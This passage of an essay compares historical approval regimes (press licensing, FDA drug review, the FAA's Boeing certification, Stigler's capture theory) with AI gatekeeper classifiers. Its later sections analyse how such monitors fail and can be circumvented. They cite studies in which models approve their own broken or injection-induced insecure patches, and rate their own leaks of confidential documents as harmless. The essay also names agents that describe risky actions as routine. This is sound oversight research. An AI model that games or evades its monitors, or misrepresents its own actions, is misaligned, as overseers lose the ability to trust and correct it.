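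The Star Chamber, a royal court, tightened England's licensing of books in 1637. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) describes how law books, histories and works on heraldry each got their own licensers, while the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed everything else. The licenser received two copies of a manuscript and kept one to compare with the printed book. Publishers had been slipping new material into reprints of licensed works, so reprints now needed a licence too.

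Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and for a while printers published what they pleased. The Stationers' Company, whose trade was suffering, asked Parliament in April 1643 to appoint "severe Examiners", according to Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008). Two months later, *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* banned the printing or sale of any book unless Parliament's licensers had approved it and the Company had registered it. Searchers could break down doors and seize presses. In the preamble, Parliament admitted that its earlier orders had "taken little or no effect", because so many people had set up private presses. Parliament's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* divided the work by subject and named twelve men for divinity.

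After the monarchy returned, Parliament passed a fuller version in 1662, *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*. It required the licenser to testify that a book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners, and the printer to print that licence, with the licenser's name, at the front. The Act also reduced the number of master printers to twenty as places fell vacant, required imported books to enter through the port of London and forbade carpenters and smiths to make a press without telling the Company. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) explains that Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor of the Press in 1663, licensed the books that fell outside the Act's categories and led the hunt for unlicensed printing. The Act lapsed from 1679 to 1685 and expired for good in 1695.

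The licence resembles a gatekeeper model's verdict, since it applied to one text at a time and came before publication. The limits on presses and ports are more like a sandbox because they restricted what a printer could do, regardless of what he meant to print. Parliament evidently did not expect licensers to succeed without such limits. OpenAI also combines the two by putting Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox.

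### Approving the producer once

Professional licensing approves a person, whose later work needs no approval. An English Act of 1511 barred anyone from practising medicine in or near London until the Bishop of London or the Dean of St Paul's had examined him with the help of four doctors. In West Virginia in the 1880s, a doctor could qualify by holding a degree from a medical college that the state board considered reputable, passing an examination, or having practised in the state for ten years. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, and the board did not recognise his college. A court convicted him of continuing to practise without a licence, and in 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because patients can seldom judge a doctor's competence for themselves.

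A licensed doctor can write thousands of prescriptions without asking for approval. The licensing board may later suspend or revoke the licence, usually after a complaint. This is far quicker than approving each prescription, but it assumes that a doctor who was competent when examined will stay competent.

The AI practice closest to licensing doctors is testing a model before its release. Another is giving an agent standing permission to act alone after it has done well in a trial. Test results predict later behavior less reliably for agents than for doctors, because an agent that passed every test can still obey instructions planted in a web page it reads an hour later. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the old test results may not apply to the new version. But every copy of a version is the same, so one examination can cover millions of copies.

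| Form of approval | What the approver examines | Nearest AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Imprimatur, English press licence | Each text, before printing | A gatekeeper model's verdict on each action or answer |
| Limits on presses and ports | The proposer's tools and routes | A sandbox |
| Medical licence | The person, once, with possible revocation | Tests before a model's release, or standing permission for an agent |
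| Drug approval | The product, once, for all later sales | Approval of one version of a model |
| Index of Prohibited Books | Works already in circulation | A monitor, with removal or penalties afterwards |

### Milton's case against licensers

The best-known attack on prior approval came from the poet John Milton. Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica* relates that in 1643 church authorities prevented him from getting a licence for an essay in favour of divorce. The following year he published *Areopagitica*, without a licence, urging Parliament to drop its new licensing rule. He still accepted that printers should register their names and that the authorities could punish a harmful book after publication, and he would not have tolerated Catholic works at all. He also traced licensing back to the popes and the Inquisition. That must have stung a Protestant Parliament, but only his other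 arguments bear on whether licensing works.

Milton first asked who would take the job of licenser. Deciding whether a book may be published takes unusual learning and judgement, but people with those qualities have better uses for their time than reading manuscripts they did not choose, many of them huge and barely legible. Milton claimed that the current licensers already wanted to be rid of the job, and predicted that their successors would be "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". Parliament could not answer this by pointing to the able ministers on its first list, because the argument concerns who stays in the job. It might have answered by offering better pay or rotating the duty.

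Milton also argued that licensing hindered revision. Good authors keep improving a book while the printer is setting it, perhaps a dozen times. The printer dares not depart from the licensed copy, so the author must take each change back to the same licenser, who may be out or busy. Meanwhile, either the press stands idle or the author drops the improvement. If he was right, licensing made even approved books worse, and counting refusals would not have revealed the harm.

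Milton's argument about new truth is probably his best, because it doesn't assume that the licenser is stupid or lazy. A licenser's commission requires him to pass only what people already accept. New truths tend to look less plausible at first than familiar errors do, so he is most likely to refuse a book when it has something important to add. A wiser licenser would not help much, because he would have the same commission. How far this holds depends on the wording of the standard. A licenser who must reject anything contrary to received opinion has to refuse a new theory of the heart, while one who looks only for treason can pass it.

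Finally, Milton argued that licensing fails to stop what it targets. A royalist newspaper attacking Parliament circulated in London every week despite the Ordinance. For licensing to work, he argued, Parliament would also have to examine every old and foreign book, as well as music, dancing and conversation, since people learn bad ideas from those too. Parliament's own preamble supports him on the facts, and the historian Mendle judges the Ordinance only partly successful.

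This last argument is in tension with the one about new truth. If forbidden books get out anyway, true ones should too, as *Areopagitica* itself did. Milton could have replied that careful scholars obey the law and wait for a licence, while people who secretly print libels never apply for one. In that case, licensing would mostly restrict people who were unlikely to do harm.

These arguments rested on Milton's confidence that truth would beat falsehood in "a free and open encounter". First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks* presents this as the classic argument for a marketplace of ideas. The argument holds only if people can undo the harm of a bad publication by arguing against it. They often can when the publication is a pamphlet, though less so if it starts a riot, but no argument can undo the harm of a drug that injures a child before birth.

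### Thalidomide and the case for a gatekeeper

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. A month later, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. Her superiors expected an easy case. Congress had passed a law in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. Under that law, the drug would be approved automatically, and the company could start selling it, unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

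Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, found the application thin. Much of the safety evidence was doctors' testimonials, and the company knew little about how the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey declared the application incomplete shortly before the deadline. Merrell sent more material, which started another 60-day review period, and she objected again. The company contacted her or her superiors about fifty times to press for a decision.

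In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after months on the drug. Merrell had not told her of any such problem. She asked the company for more data and, that spring, for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had helped show that rabbit foetuses could not break down quinine as adult rabbits do, so she had reason to suspect that a drug could be safe for a mother and still harm her child. In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to an epidemic of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

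Estimates put the number of children affected by thalidomide at more than 10,000 worldwide, including 17 the FDA counted in the United States. The U.S. cases occurred partly because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigation", and Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors.

Kelsey could refuse thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the burden of proof lay on the company and gaps in the evidence were enough for a refusal. This is the main advantage of prior approval over correction afterwards. West Germany took the drug off the market after Lenz's warning, but it had already caused birth defects there. American doctors already had other sedatives, so B, the harm from wrongly refusing this one, was small, while H, the harm from wrongly approving it, was enormous. Under the threshold B / (B + H), she was right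 to refuse even if she thought the drug was probably safe. For a new drug against an untreatable cancer, B would have been much larger, and the same caution might have led to deaths.

One success does not show that gatekeepers usually work. Canada also required companies to submit new drugs to its regulator, which let Merrell sell thalidomide from April 1961, and the drug stayed on sale until March 1962. Both countries had a gatekeeper, and the outcomes differed because the American reviewer read the application more closely. Milton expected the job to attract only the dull and the lazy, and Kelsey is a counterexample. But a system is fragile if it depends on having a reviewer as careful as she was.

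Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, whereas previously it could go ahead if the FDA did not object. In the terms used for gatekeeper models, the system changed from failing open to failing closed. Companies also had to tell the FDA before testing a drug on people, and doctors generally had to obtain patients' consent. These rules narrowed the route by which thalidomide had reached American women. The best-known part of the law, which requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative.

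### What carries over to gatekeeper models

These cases can inform the design of a gatekeeper model only if the model resembles the older approvers in three basic ways. It must be able to stop a proposal, as every gatekeeper can by definition. It must decide with imperfect knowledge, because an approver who could foresee every consequence would face no difficult tradeoff. And other people must bear much of the harm from its mistakes. The licenser who refused a good book lost nothing by it, and a classifier that blocks a harmless command loses nothing either. Auto mode and Auto-review meet all three conditions.

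Part of Milton's case does not carry over. He complained that licensing insults a grown scholar by treating him like a schoolboy, but nobody is insulted when a classifier stops an agent from deleting a folder. A person may well feel insulted, though, when a chat classifier refuses their honest question.

Models also differ from human approvers in ways that affect the comparison. They decide in seconds, and an operator can run as many copies as the work requires, all applying the same standard and making much the same mistakes. They have no career to protect and do not get bored. Developers can test them on thousands of cases before relying on them, which was not possible with a human censor such as Roger L'Estrange. A model may also share much of its training with the proposer. Catholic censors often attended the same seminaries as the authors they judged, but they were never as alike as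 two models can be. History therefore offers little guidance on shared blind spots, and evidence about them has to come from experiments on models.

The historical comparison is weakest for delay. The author Milton described had to walk back to a licenser, who might be out, to get changes approved. An agent can resubmit a changed command at once, and running more copies of the gatekeeper can clear a queue. But this speed helps only if reading is the slow part of the review. Kelsey's review took so long mainly because the evidence she wanted did not exist yet, and a gatekeeper model that requires an hour-long test before approving a change will delay it by an hour. Work also waits for a person when auto mode reaches its limit on blocked actions.

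Capture is still a risk with gatekeeper models, but it is more likely to come through whoever sets the rules than through corruption of the gatekeeper. A model can't take a bribe or seek a bishopric, and a developer can test it for favouritism by submitting the same proposal under different names. The weaknesses of individual licensers are therefore much less relevant here. But the Stationers did not need to corrupt any licenser, because Parliament had written their interests into the law. Similarly, the company that sells a coding agent often supplies the gatekeeper and chooses how strict it is, and may do so in ways that protect its own interests.

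Gatekeeper models differ from earlier approval regimes in ways that make ossification less likely in some respects and more likely in others. The Council of Trent's ten rules on books, issued in 1564, stayed formally in force until 1897, though custom had eroded some of them. Anthropic, by contrast, revised auto mode's classifier and retested it within months. Frequent testing makes an outdated standard easier to notice, but only if the test cases keep up with the work, and developers mostly collect cases from work that agents have already done. Copying one classifier many times makes ossification worse, because every copy will tend to refuse the same unusual action. Twelve divinity licensers could disagree, so an unusual book had some chance of finding a sympathetic one. Milton's argument about new truth therefore applies almost fully to gatekeeper models wherever the standard favours what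 is familiar.

How easily a gatekeeper can be circumvented depends on who is trying. In the seventeenth century, Parliament could not find every press, but an operator controls the machine on which an agent runs and can close most of the routes out of it. However, an agent can try many variants of a blocked action in the time a printer needed to move his press, and a trick that works on one copy of the gatekeeper will probably work on the others. Testing helps to find such tricks first, but attackers can run tests too. Human users are in much the same position as early modern publishers, since a programmer who finds a gatekeeper too strict can switch to another tool in an afternoon. Putnam (1906), in *The censorship of the Church of Rome*, describes how the book trade moved from places under the Index's rules to places with weaker censorship or, as in Holland, none.

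## Capture: when the gatekeeper serves those it approves

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that pleas like the Stationers' for stricter licensing are typical. He thought that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

### Why producers want a gatekeeper

Stigler argued that established firms tend to prefer government limits on who may enter their trade over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Road carriers needed a federal certificate to work between states, and their number fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight.

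The public loses by such rules, so Stigler had to explain why voters put up with them. Suppose a rule lets ten firms overcharge ten million customers by $3 each a year, or $30 million in total. Each firm gains about $3 million, so it would make sense for it to spend a lot on lobbying to keep the rule, but no customer would spend an evening reading about the rule to save $3. ProMarket (2021) traces this argument to Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

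Elections don't correct the imbalance, because people vote rarely and on all issues at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and the many people he has saved a few dollars each won't notice. The industries give the party that helps them votes, donations and campaign work. Stigler concluded that lecturing regulators about the public interest is useless. A reformer has to change whose support regulators depend on and what they are rewarded for.

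His evidence is uneven. The most striking example is trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Wear on the roads can't explain that difference. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them worked in large cities. Across eleven occupations, only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

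Later writers have narrowed the claim. An anniversary essay in ProMarket calls overclaiming perhaps the article's most notable weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version, in which a rule can protect the public and still favour established firms. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The FDA could therefore have been right to keep thalidomide out while also sheltering big drug companies from competition. This version is more plausible than Stigler's, and it means that evidence of a gatekeeper doing some good doesn't prove that nobody has captured it.

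Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He was mainly explaining how an industry gets the rules it wants. A gatekeeper can also drift toward serving those it approves while applying rules that were neutral at the start. It may want money or jobs from them, it may know only what they tell it, or it may have come to see the work as they do. These are separate routes to capture, although they often operate together.

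Capture can raise either error rate, depending on whom the gatekeeper serves. A gatekeeper that serves established producers refuses too many newcomers, which raises its false-block rate, while one that serves the current applicant approves too much, which raises its miss rate.

### Interest: the Stationers' Company

The crown wanted somebody to find illegal presses, and the Stationers' Company wanted to stop outsiders from reprinting its members' books. From 1566 they worked together. The Company's officers searched printing houses, and the law protected its members' registered titles and the printing privileges granted by the crown. Deazley explains that the Licensing Act of 1662 kept this protection and split the fines for printing somebody else's title equally between the crown and the owner. An officer searching for treason could therefore also look for pirated copies, which cost his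 own Company money.

In November 1660, a group of printers who resented the booksellers' hold over the Company asked Charles II for a company of their own. They promised him that it was the only way to prevent "seditious and heretical books". The petition failed, but the printers evidently knew what the crown would want in exchange for a monopoly.

L'Estrange, the Surveyor of the Press, did not trust the Stationers to police the press. In the tract that won him the post, he argued that the printers and booksellers who were supposed to help control the press were undermining that control. The 1662 Act had already given the king's messengers a share in the searches, which earlier decrees had left to the Company alone. If L'Estrange was right, the crown was getting little enforcement in exchange for the monopoly it had granted.

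The monopoly also hurt readers. In 1693 the philosopher John Locke complained about it to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, and asked him to "have some care of book-buyers". The Company's members held exclusive rights to the ancient Latin authors, and Locke found their editions expensive and bad. The following year he wrote a longer attack on the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". He thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of people who had died before printing existed. For newer books, he suggested ending a publisher's right 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. He also defended the liberty to print, but most of his anger was about the monopoly.

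Clarke took these complaints to the House of Commons, which refused to renew the Act in 1695. The Commons gave the House of Lords reasons much like Locke's: that the Act had not achieved its purpose, that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable books, and that the Company had abused its position to restrain trade. Members also mentioned the danger of an oppressive new licenser, but more of their argument concerned the book trade.

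The Stationers' history supports Stigler's account of how such arrangements begin better than it supports his pessimism about ending them. Because the Company was compact and its customers were scattered, its monopoly should have been safe, and for well over a century it mostly was. It fell when an unusually determined buyer of Latin books, who had a friend in Parliament, opposed it. The Company then lobbied for new protection, which led to the first copyright act, the Statute of Anne of 1710. That law protected books without requiring anyone to approve their contents, which shows that the crown's interest in censorship could be separated from the trade's interest in property.

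### Shared outlook: the North Carolina dental board

It is harder to prove that an approver shares a profession's outlook than that they have a financial interest in it, because sincere agreement leaves no record of payment. The clearest legal treatment of the problem is the Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). The board licenses the state's dentists, and by law six of its eight members must be practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists. The other two are a dental hygienist and a "consumer" appointed by the governor.

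Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less, some from kiosks in shopping malls, and dentists complained to the board. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The board also wrote to mall operators, suggesting that they consider evicting the kiosks, and the whiteners stopped offering the service.

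State law did not say whether whitening teeth counts as dentistry. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed, or asked a court for an order. It sent letters instead, which required no approval from anyone outside the profession. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, later found extensive evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

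Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening, but the Court did not accuse them of bad faith. It reasoned that a professional's ethical standards can mix with his wish to avoid competition "in a way difficult even for market participants to discern". After years of training, a dentist may honestly believe that only dentists should work on teeth. If so, replacing the board's dentists with more honest ones would change little.

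The Court therefore looked at the board's structure rather than its members' motives. Six justices held that when active members of an occupation control its licensing board, the board is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not participate in the market. The mere possibility that the supervisor might step in is not enough. Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that competition law doesn't apply to a state agency and, as Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine* quotes him, "that is the end of the matter". His objection concerned the reach of federal law, so he left the majority's description of the risk largely unchallenged.

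One board's behaviour is weak evidence about licensing in general. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license more heavily than others, and found that licensing raises wages and reduces the number of people doing the work. Customers seemed to value the licensed service more, which offset most, but not all, of the higher price, and workers and customers together ended up worse off.

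Licensing can also save lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied early twentieth-century American laws on midwives and found that fewer mothers died where midwives had to hold a licence. The two findings are compatible. Some midwives then had little training, and a mistake could kill, so even a crude test of competence could do a lot of good. A board that excludes cheap teeth whiteners prevents much less harm but still imposes a cost on customers. A licensing rule of the first kind can also become the second if the board keeps widening the range of work that needs a licence.

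### Information: what Boeing told the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority when the company was developing the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, including two dozen engineers.

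Delegation was meant to free the FAA to focus on whatever was new or dangerous. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. These included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot.

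A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. Before each crash, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2013 its staff decided to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved this. In 2016 another asked whether repeated activation would cause pilots trouble. Boeing decided that it broke no requirement, and the question never reached the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and had judged the result "catastrophic". Several of the employees acting for the FAA also knew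 about that test, but no rule required them to pass it on.

Under an older system, the engineers who acted for the FAA had regular contact with someone at the agency. A newer system put Boeing's managers between the engineers and the agency, partly to reduce the number of enquiries FAA specialists received. This saved time, but it also let Boeing, the proposer, decide which doubts the FAA, the gatekeeper, would hear about.

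The House report calls this regulatory capture. Other investigators were less harsh, but their findings fit the same account. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the process still produced a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the inspector general's explanation that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. An honest and independent FAA engineer could have made the same mistake with the same documents, so information should count as a separate route.

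Interest and outlook also played some part. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. The House report also describes two disputes, over rudder cables and lightning protection, in which senior FAA managers overrode their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, said Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA retested the plane after the crashes.

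The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That impressive record supports delegation, but it leaves out both of the planes that crashed, which belonged to foreign airlines, and it came mostly from designs that engineers understood well. Delegation seems to fail when something is new and the people who know about it have a reason to call it routine.

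A gatekeeper model that relies on an agent's summary of its own action depends on the party it is reviewing, as the FAA did with Boeing. An agent that describes a deletion as "routine cleanup" is doing roughly what Boeing did when it described MCAS as an addition to an old system, even if there is no intent to deceive. Anthropic removed much of this influence by hiding the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, while OpenAI's Auto-review still reads the agent's visible messages.

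### When one company owns both models

Capture by interest can only reach a gatekeeper model through whoever sets its rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI each set the rules for the gatekeepers that check the agents they sell. This gives each company roughly the kind of control that nobody would let Boeing have over the FAA: choosing its engineers, setting their standards and retraining them when they refuse too much.

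This arguably leads to capture because the company earns money when people use its agent. If the gatekeeper wrongly refuses an action, the user sees it at once and may complain or move to a rival. If it wrongly approves one, often nobody notices, and the victim may be a stranger whose data has leaked and who has never heard of the gatekeeper. The company therefore receives many complaints about refusals and few about approvals. Engineers who respond to complaints will loosen the rules a little each time. Each change can be right on its own, because it removes a real mistake, but few reports prompt them to tighten the rules again. The company ends up feeling most of B but only part of H, so its threshold B/(B + H) ends up too high.

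In Stigler's account, customers fail to organise because each loses so little. The strangers in this argument may lose a lot, but they are just as scattered and often don't know whom to blame.

This argument rests on incentives, not on a documented case of a company loosening its gatekeeper to please customers, and some evidence counts against it. The customer is often the victim of a wrong approval, and will complain if an agent deletes his production database. Anthropic published auto mode's unflattering miss rate and later strengthened the classifier. It also pays to run chat classifiers that refuse help with chemical weapons, although a paying user who got such help would have no complaint. A company has good reasons to prevent a disaster that would make the news. The incentive to be lenient is probably strongest for moderate harms to outsiders, which are too small and scattered to cause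 a scandal or a lawsuit.

The company could also bias its gatekeeper against competitors, as the dentists did. Its classifier might flag an upload to a rival's cloud service as suspicious but approve the same upload to its own. This bias would be much easier to detect than leniency, because a test could swap the names and see whether the decision changes.

### Precision over recall

OpenAI has been unusually open about how it weighed the two kinds of error in its advisory code reviewer. In December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues explained that they had put precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct, ahead of recall, the share of real bugs that it finds. They wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let P be the probability that a comment is correct, S the loss it prevents if it is, V the cost of having a person check it, and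 F the damage from a false alarm. The reviewer should then comment if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0,

which is the same as

P > (V + F) / (S + F).

If checking took no effort, this would be the threshold B/(B + H) again, with B replaced by F, the harm from a mistaken objection, and H replaced by S, the harm from a missed bug.

The formula is sound, but the answer depends on whose losses go into S. Suppose a bug would cost the programmer $90, and checking a comment and suffering a false alarm cost him $10 each. The reviewer should speak up if it is more than 20% sure. Now suppose the same bug would also cost the people who use his software $900. S rises to $990, and the threshold falls to 2%. A reviewer tuned to the programmer's satisfaction would stay silent about every suspected bug between those two figures. Nobody would have to intend this. It would follow from measuring success by the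 programmer's reactions, which are the easiest thing to measure. (Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of the reactions to their reviewer's comments are positive.)

The defence of lenient gatekeepers is that people bypass a check that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a strict gatekeeper misses 5% of harmful actions but annoys half its users so much that they turn it off. If the two halves propose equally many harmful actions, 52.5% of them go through. A lenient gatekeeper that misses 15% but that everyone keeps on lets through only 15%. The lenient one is better for outsiders too, so leniency alone is not evidence of capture.

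This defence is strong, but it depends on how many people would switch the check off, which the company can measure and outsiders usually can't. It is also weaker where users have no choice. OpenAI requires its own staff to use Auto-review with Codex, for example, so a stricter setting there might slow people down but would not lead them to turn it off. OpenAI also lets developers tell the code reviewer how strict to be, from reporting only critical bugs to reporting everything it can find. This is convenient, but the developer who chooses the threshold may not bear the losses either.

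The code reviewer and the agent that writes the code are the same underlying model with different tasks, so their shared outlook is built in, whereas a court could only infer one among dentists. Experiments can test whether this shared outlook makes a model lenient towards its own work.

### Independent auditors

An obvious remedy is to have an outsider check the gatekeeper. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) uses the term for the auditors, law firms and similar bodies that check whether companies comply with AI laws, rather than for models. Some of these firms are long-established, but Langenbucher warns that new specialists, with little reputation to lose, have a rational incentive to please their clients with overly positive certificates.

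She would not make such auditors strictly liable when a client breaks the law. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled technical meaning, so an auditor could face lawsuits it had no reasonable way to defend against, and would protect itself by checking far too much. She proposes instead that auditors publish their general testing methods and give each client a short certificate or score. They would also need accreditation and have to follow independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies, organisations that governments authorise to assess products against EU law. Inside the client company, something like an audit committee would deal with the auditor.

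Independence rules work best against conflicts of interest. They can stop an auditor from owning shares in the company it examines or selling it advice. But a manufacturer normally chooses its notified body and pays the fee, so a strict auditor can still lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

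The rules do much less to limit an auditor's reliance on the company for information. An auditor with no financial ties to the company can still make the FAA's mistake if it tests only the cases that the company supplies. Publishing the methods would help, because outsiders could then see where the test cases came from. A yearly certificate would also be weak evidence about a gatekeeper model that its developer adjusts every few weeks.

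The Supreme Court's conditions for supervising the dentists are more demanding, and they apply fairly well to gatekeeper models. Under them, a supervisor would examine actual verdicts as well as the company's procedures, have the power to change a rule or threshold, and not sell agents itself. The outside tests of auto mode meet only some of these conditions. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs looked at real verdicts, but Anthropic commissioned their work, and as commissioned testers they can't overrule it.

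Peltzman's point about drug approval applies here too. A large AI company can afford heavy supervision more easily than a small one, so a rule against capture could protect the established companies. A cheaper measure would be to let an auditor draw its own random sample of a gatekeeper's live decisions, with users' private data removed. The sample should include approvals that nobody complained about, since the company is least likely to hear of mistakes among those.

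## Gatekeepers that share the blind spots of the models they check

Three problems that people often confuse can make a gatekeeper model too lenient towards a proposer that resembles it. In self-preference, a model choosing among several outputs tends to pick its own. In self-attribution bias, a model rates the same output more favourably if it appears to be the model's own work. In shared error, the gatekeeper makes the same mistakes as the proposer, so it approves a bad action that it would have chosen itself. None of these requires anyone to profit from the leniency, so none is capture in the strict sense, and independence rules for auditors would not prevent them.

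Concealing who wrote an output can help against self-preference and self-attribution bias, but it can't help a gatekeeper catch errors it shares with the model it checks, because the gatekeeper would accept those wrong answers regardless of who wrote them.

### Self-preference

A gatekeeper usually judges one action at a time rather than choosing among several, so self-preference matters little. It would matter more in a system where several models each write a patch and one of those models chooses which patch to use.

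The evidence for self-preference has also weakened. In a typical experiment, a judge compares its own answer with another model's. A vote for its own wrong answer may reflect favouritism or just an inability to identify the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote on average, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the four earlier studies they repeated, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

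Much of the apparent self-preference came from judges' lack of knowledge, and a judge that lacks the same knowledge as the model it checks makes the same errors. Some self-preference remains, however. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is stronger when judges recognise an output as their own, especially on programming problems.

### Self-attribution bias

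In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the same actions while varying who appeared to have produced them. A chat transcript alternates between user and assistant turns, and text in an assistant turn appears to the model as its own earlier output. In the neutral format, the researchers put the action in a user turn of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the other formats, they put the action in an assistant turn, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one.

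Some of the tasks involved patches for real bugs in GitHub projects. In others, the model operated a computer. For example, it dealt with phishing emails and fake virus warnings, or it handled a company's mail while facing replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

For the code, the researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect rater scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in the next reply, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. The model therefore ranked the wrong patch first in about 11 of every 100 pairs in the same-reply format, compared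 with about 1 in the neutral format.

The drop occurred because ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, an operator could have raised the approval cut-off and lost nothing. When broken and working patches get similar ratings, a higher cut-off blocks more broken patches but also more working ones.

In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in project files that posed as notes from the maintainers and asked for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, which was an extreme case, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be its own. For a gatekeeper, this would be a fivefold rise in the miss rate, and the misses would be especially harmful because an agent that had fallen for an attacker's instruction would then approve the result. Claude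 Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format and at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated its code did not consistently shrink the bias, so the ratings don't seem to be merely hasty judgements. The model reasons from a transcript in which it has already committed itself to the action, so it can presumably defend the action as easily as criticise it.

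Ordinary testing can hide the bias. When a different model had written the code, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in formats that presented the code as the rater's own. The effect was therefore strongest when the rater really had written the code, although on some of the computer tasks a shift also appeared with scenarios the researchers had prepared in advance. Developers often test a gatekeeper on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. Such a test could give an AUROC of 0.99 for a gatekeeper that scores 0.89 in use, and a threshold based on that test would be too lenient.

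All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were short. Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the effect would be in a session lasting hours.

### Judging in a fresh context

Telling the model outright who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, attributed it to another model or named no author.

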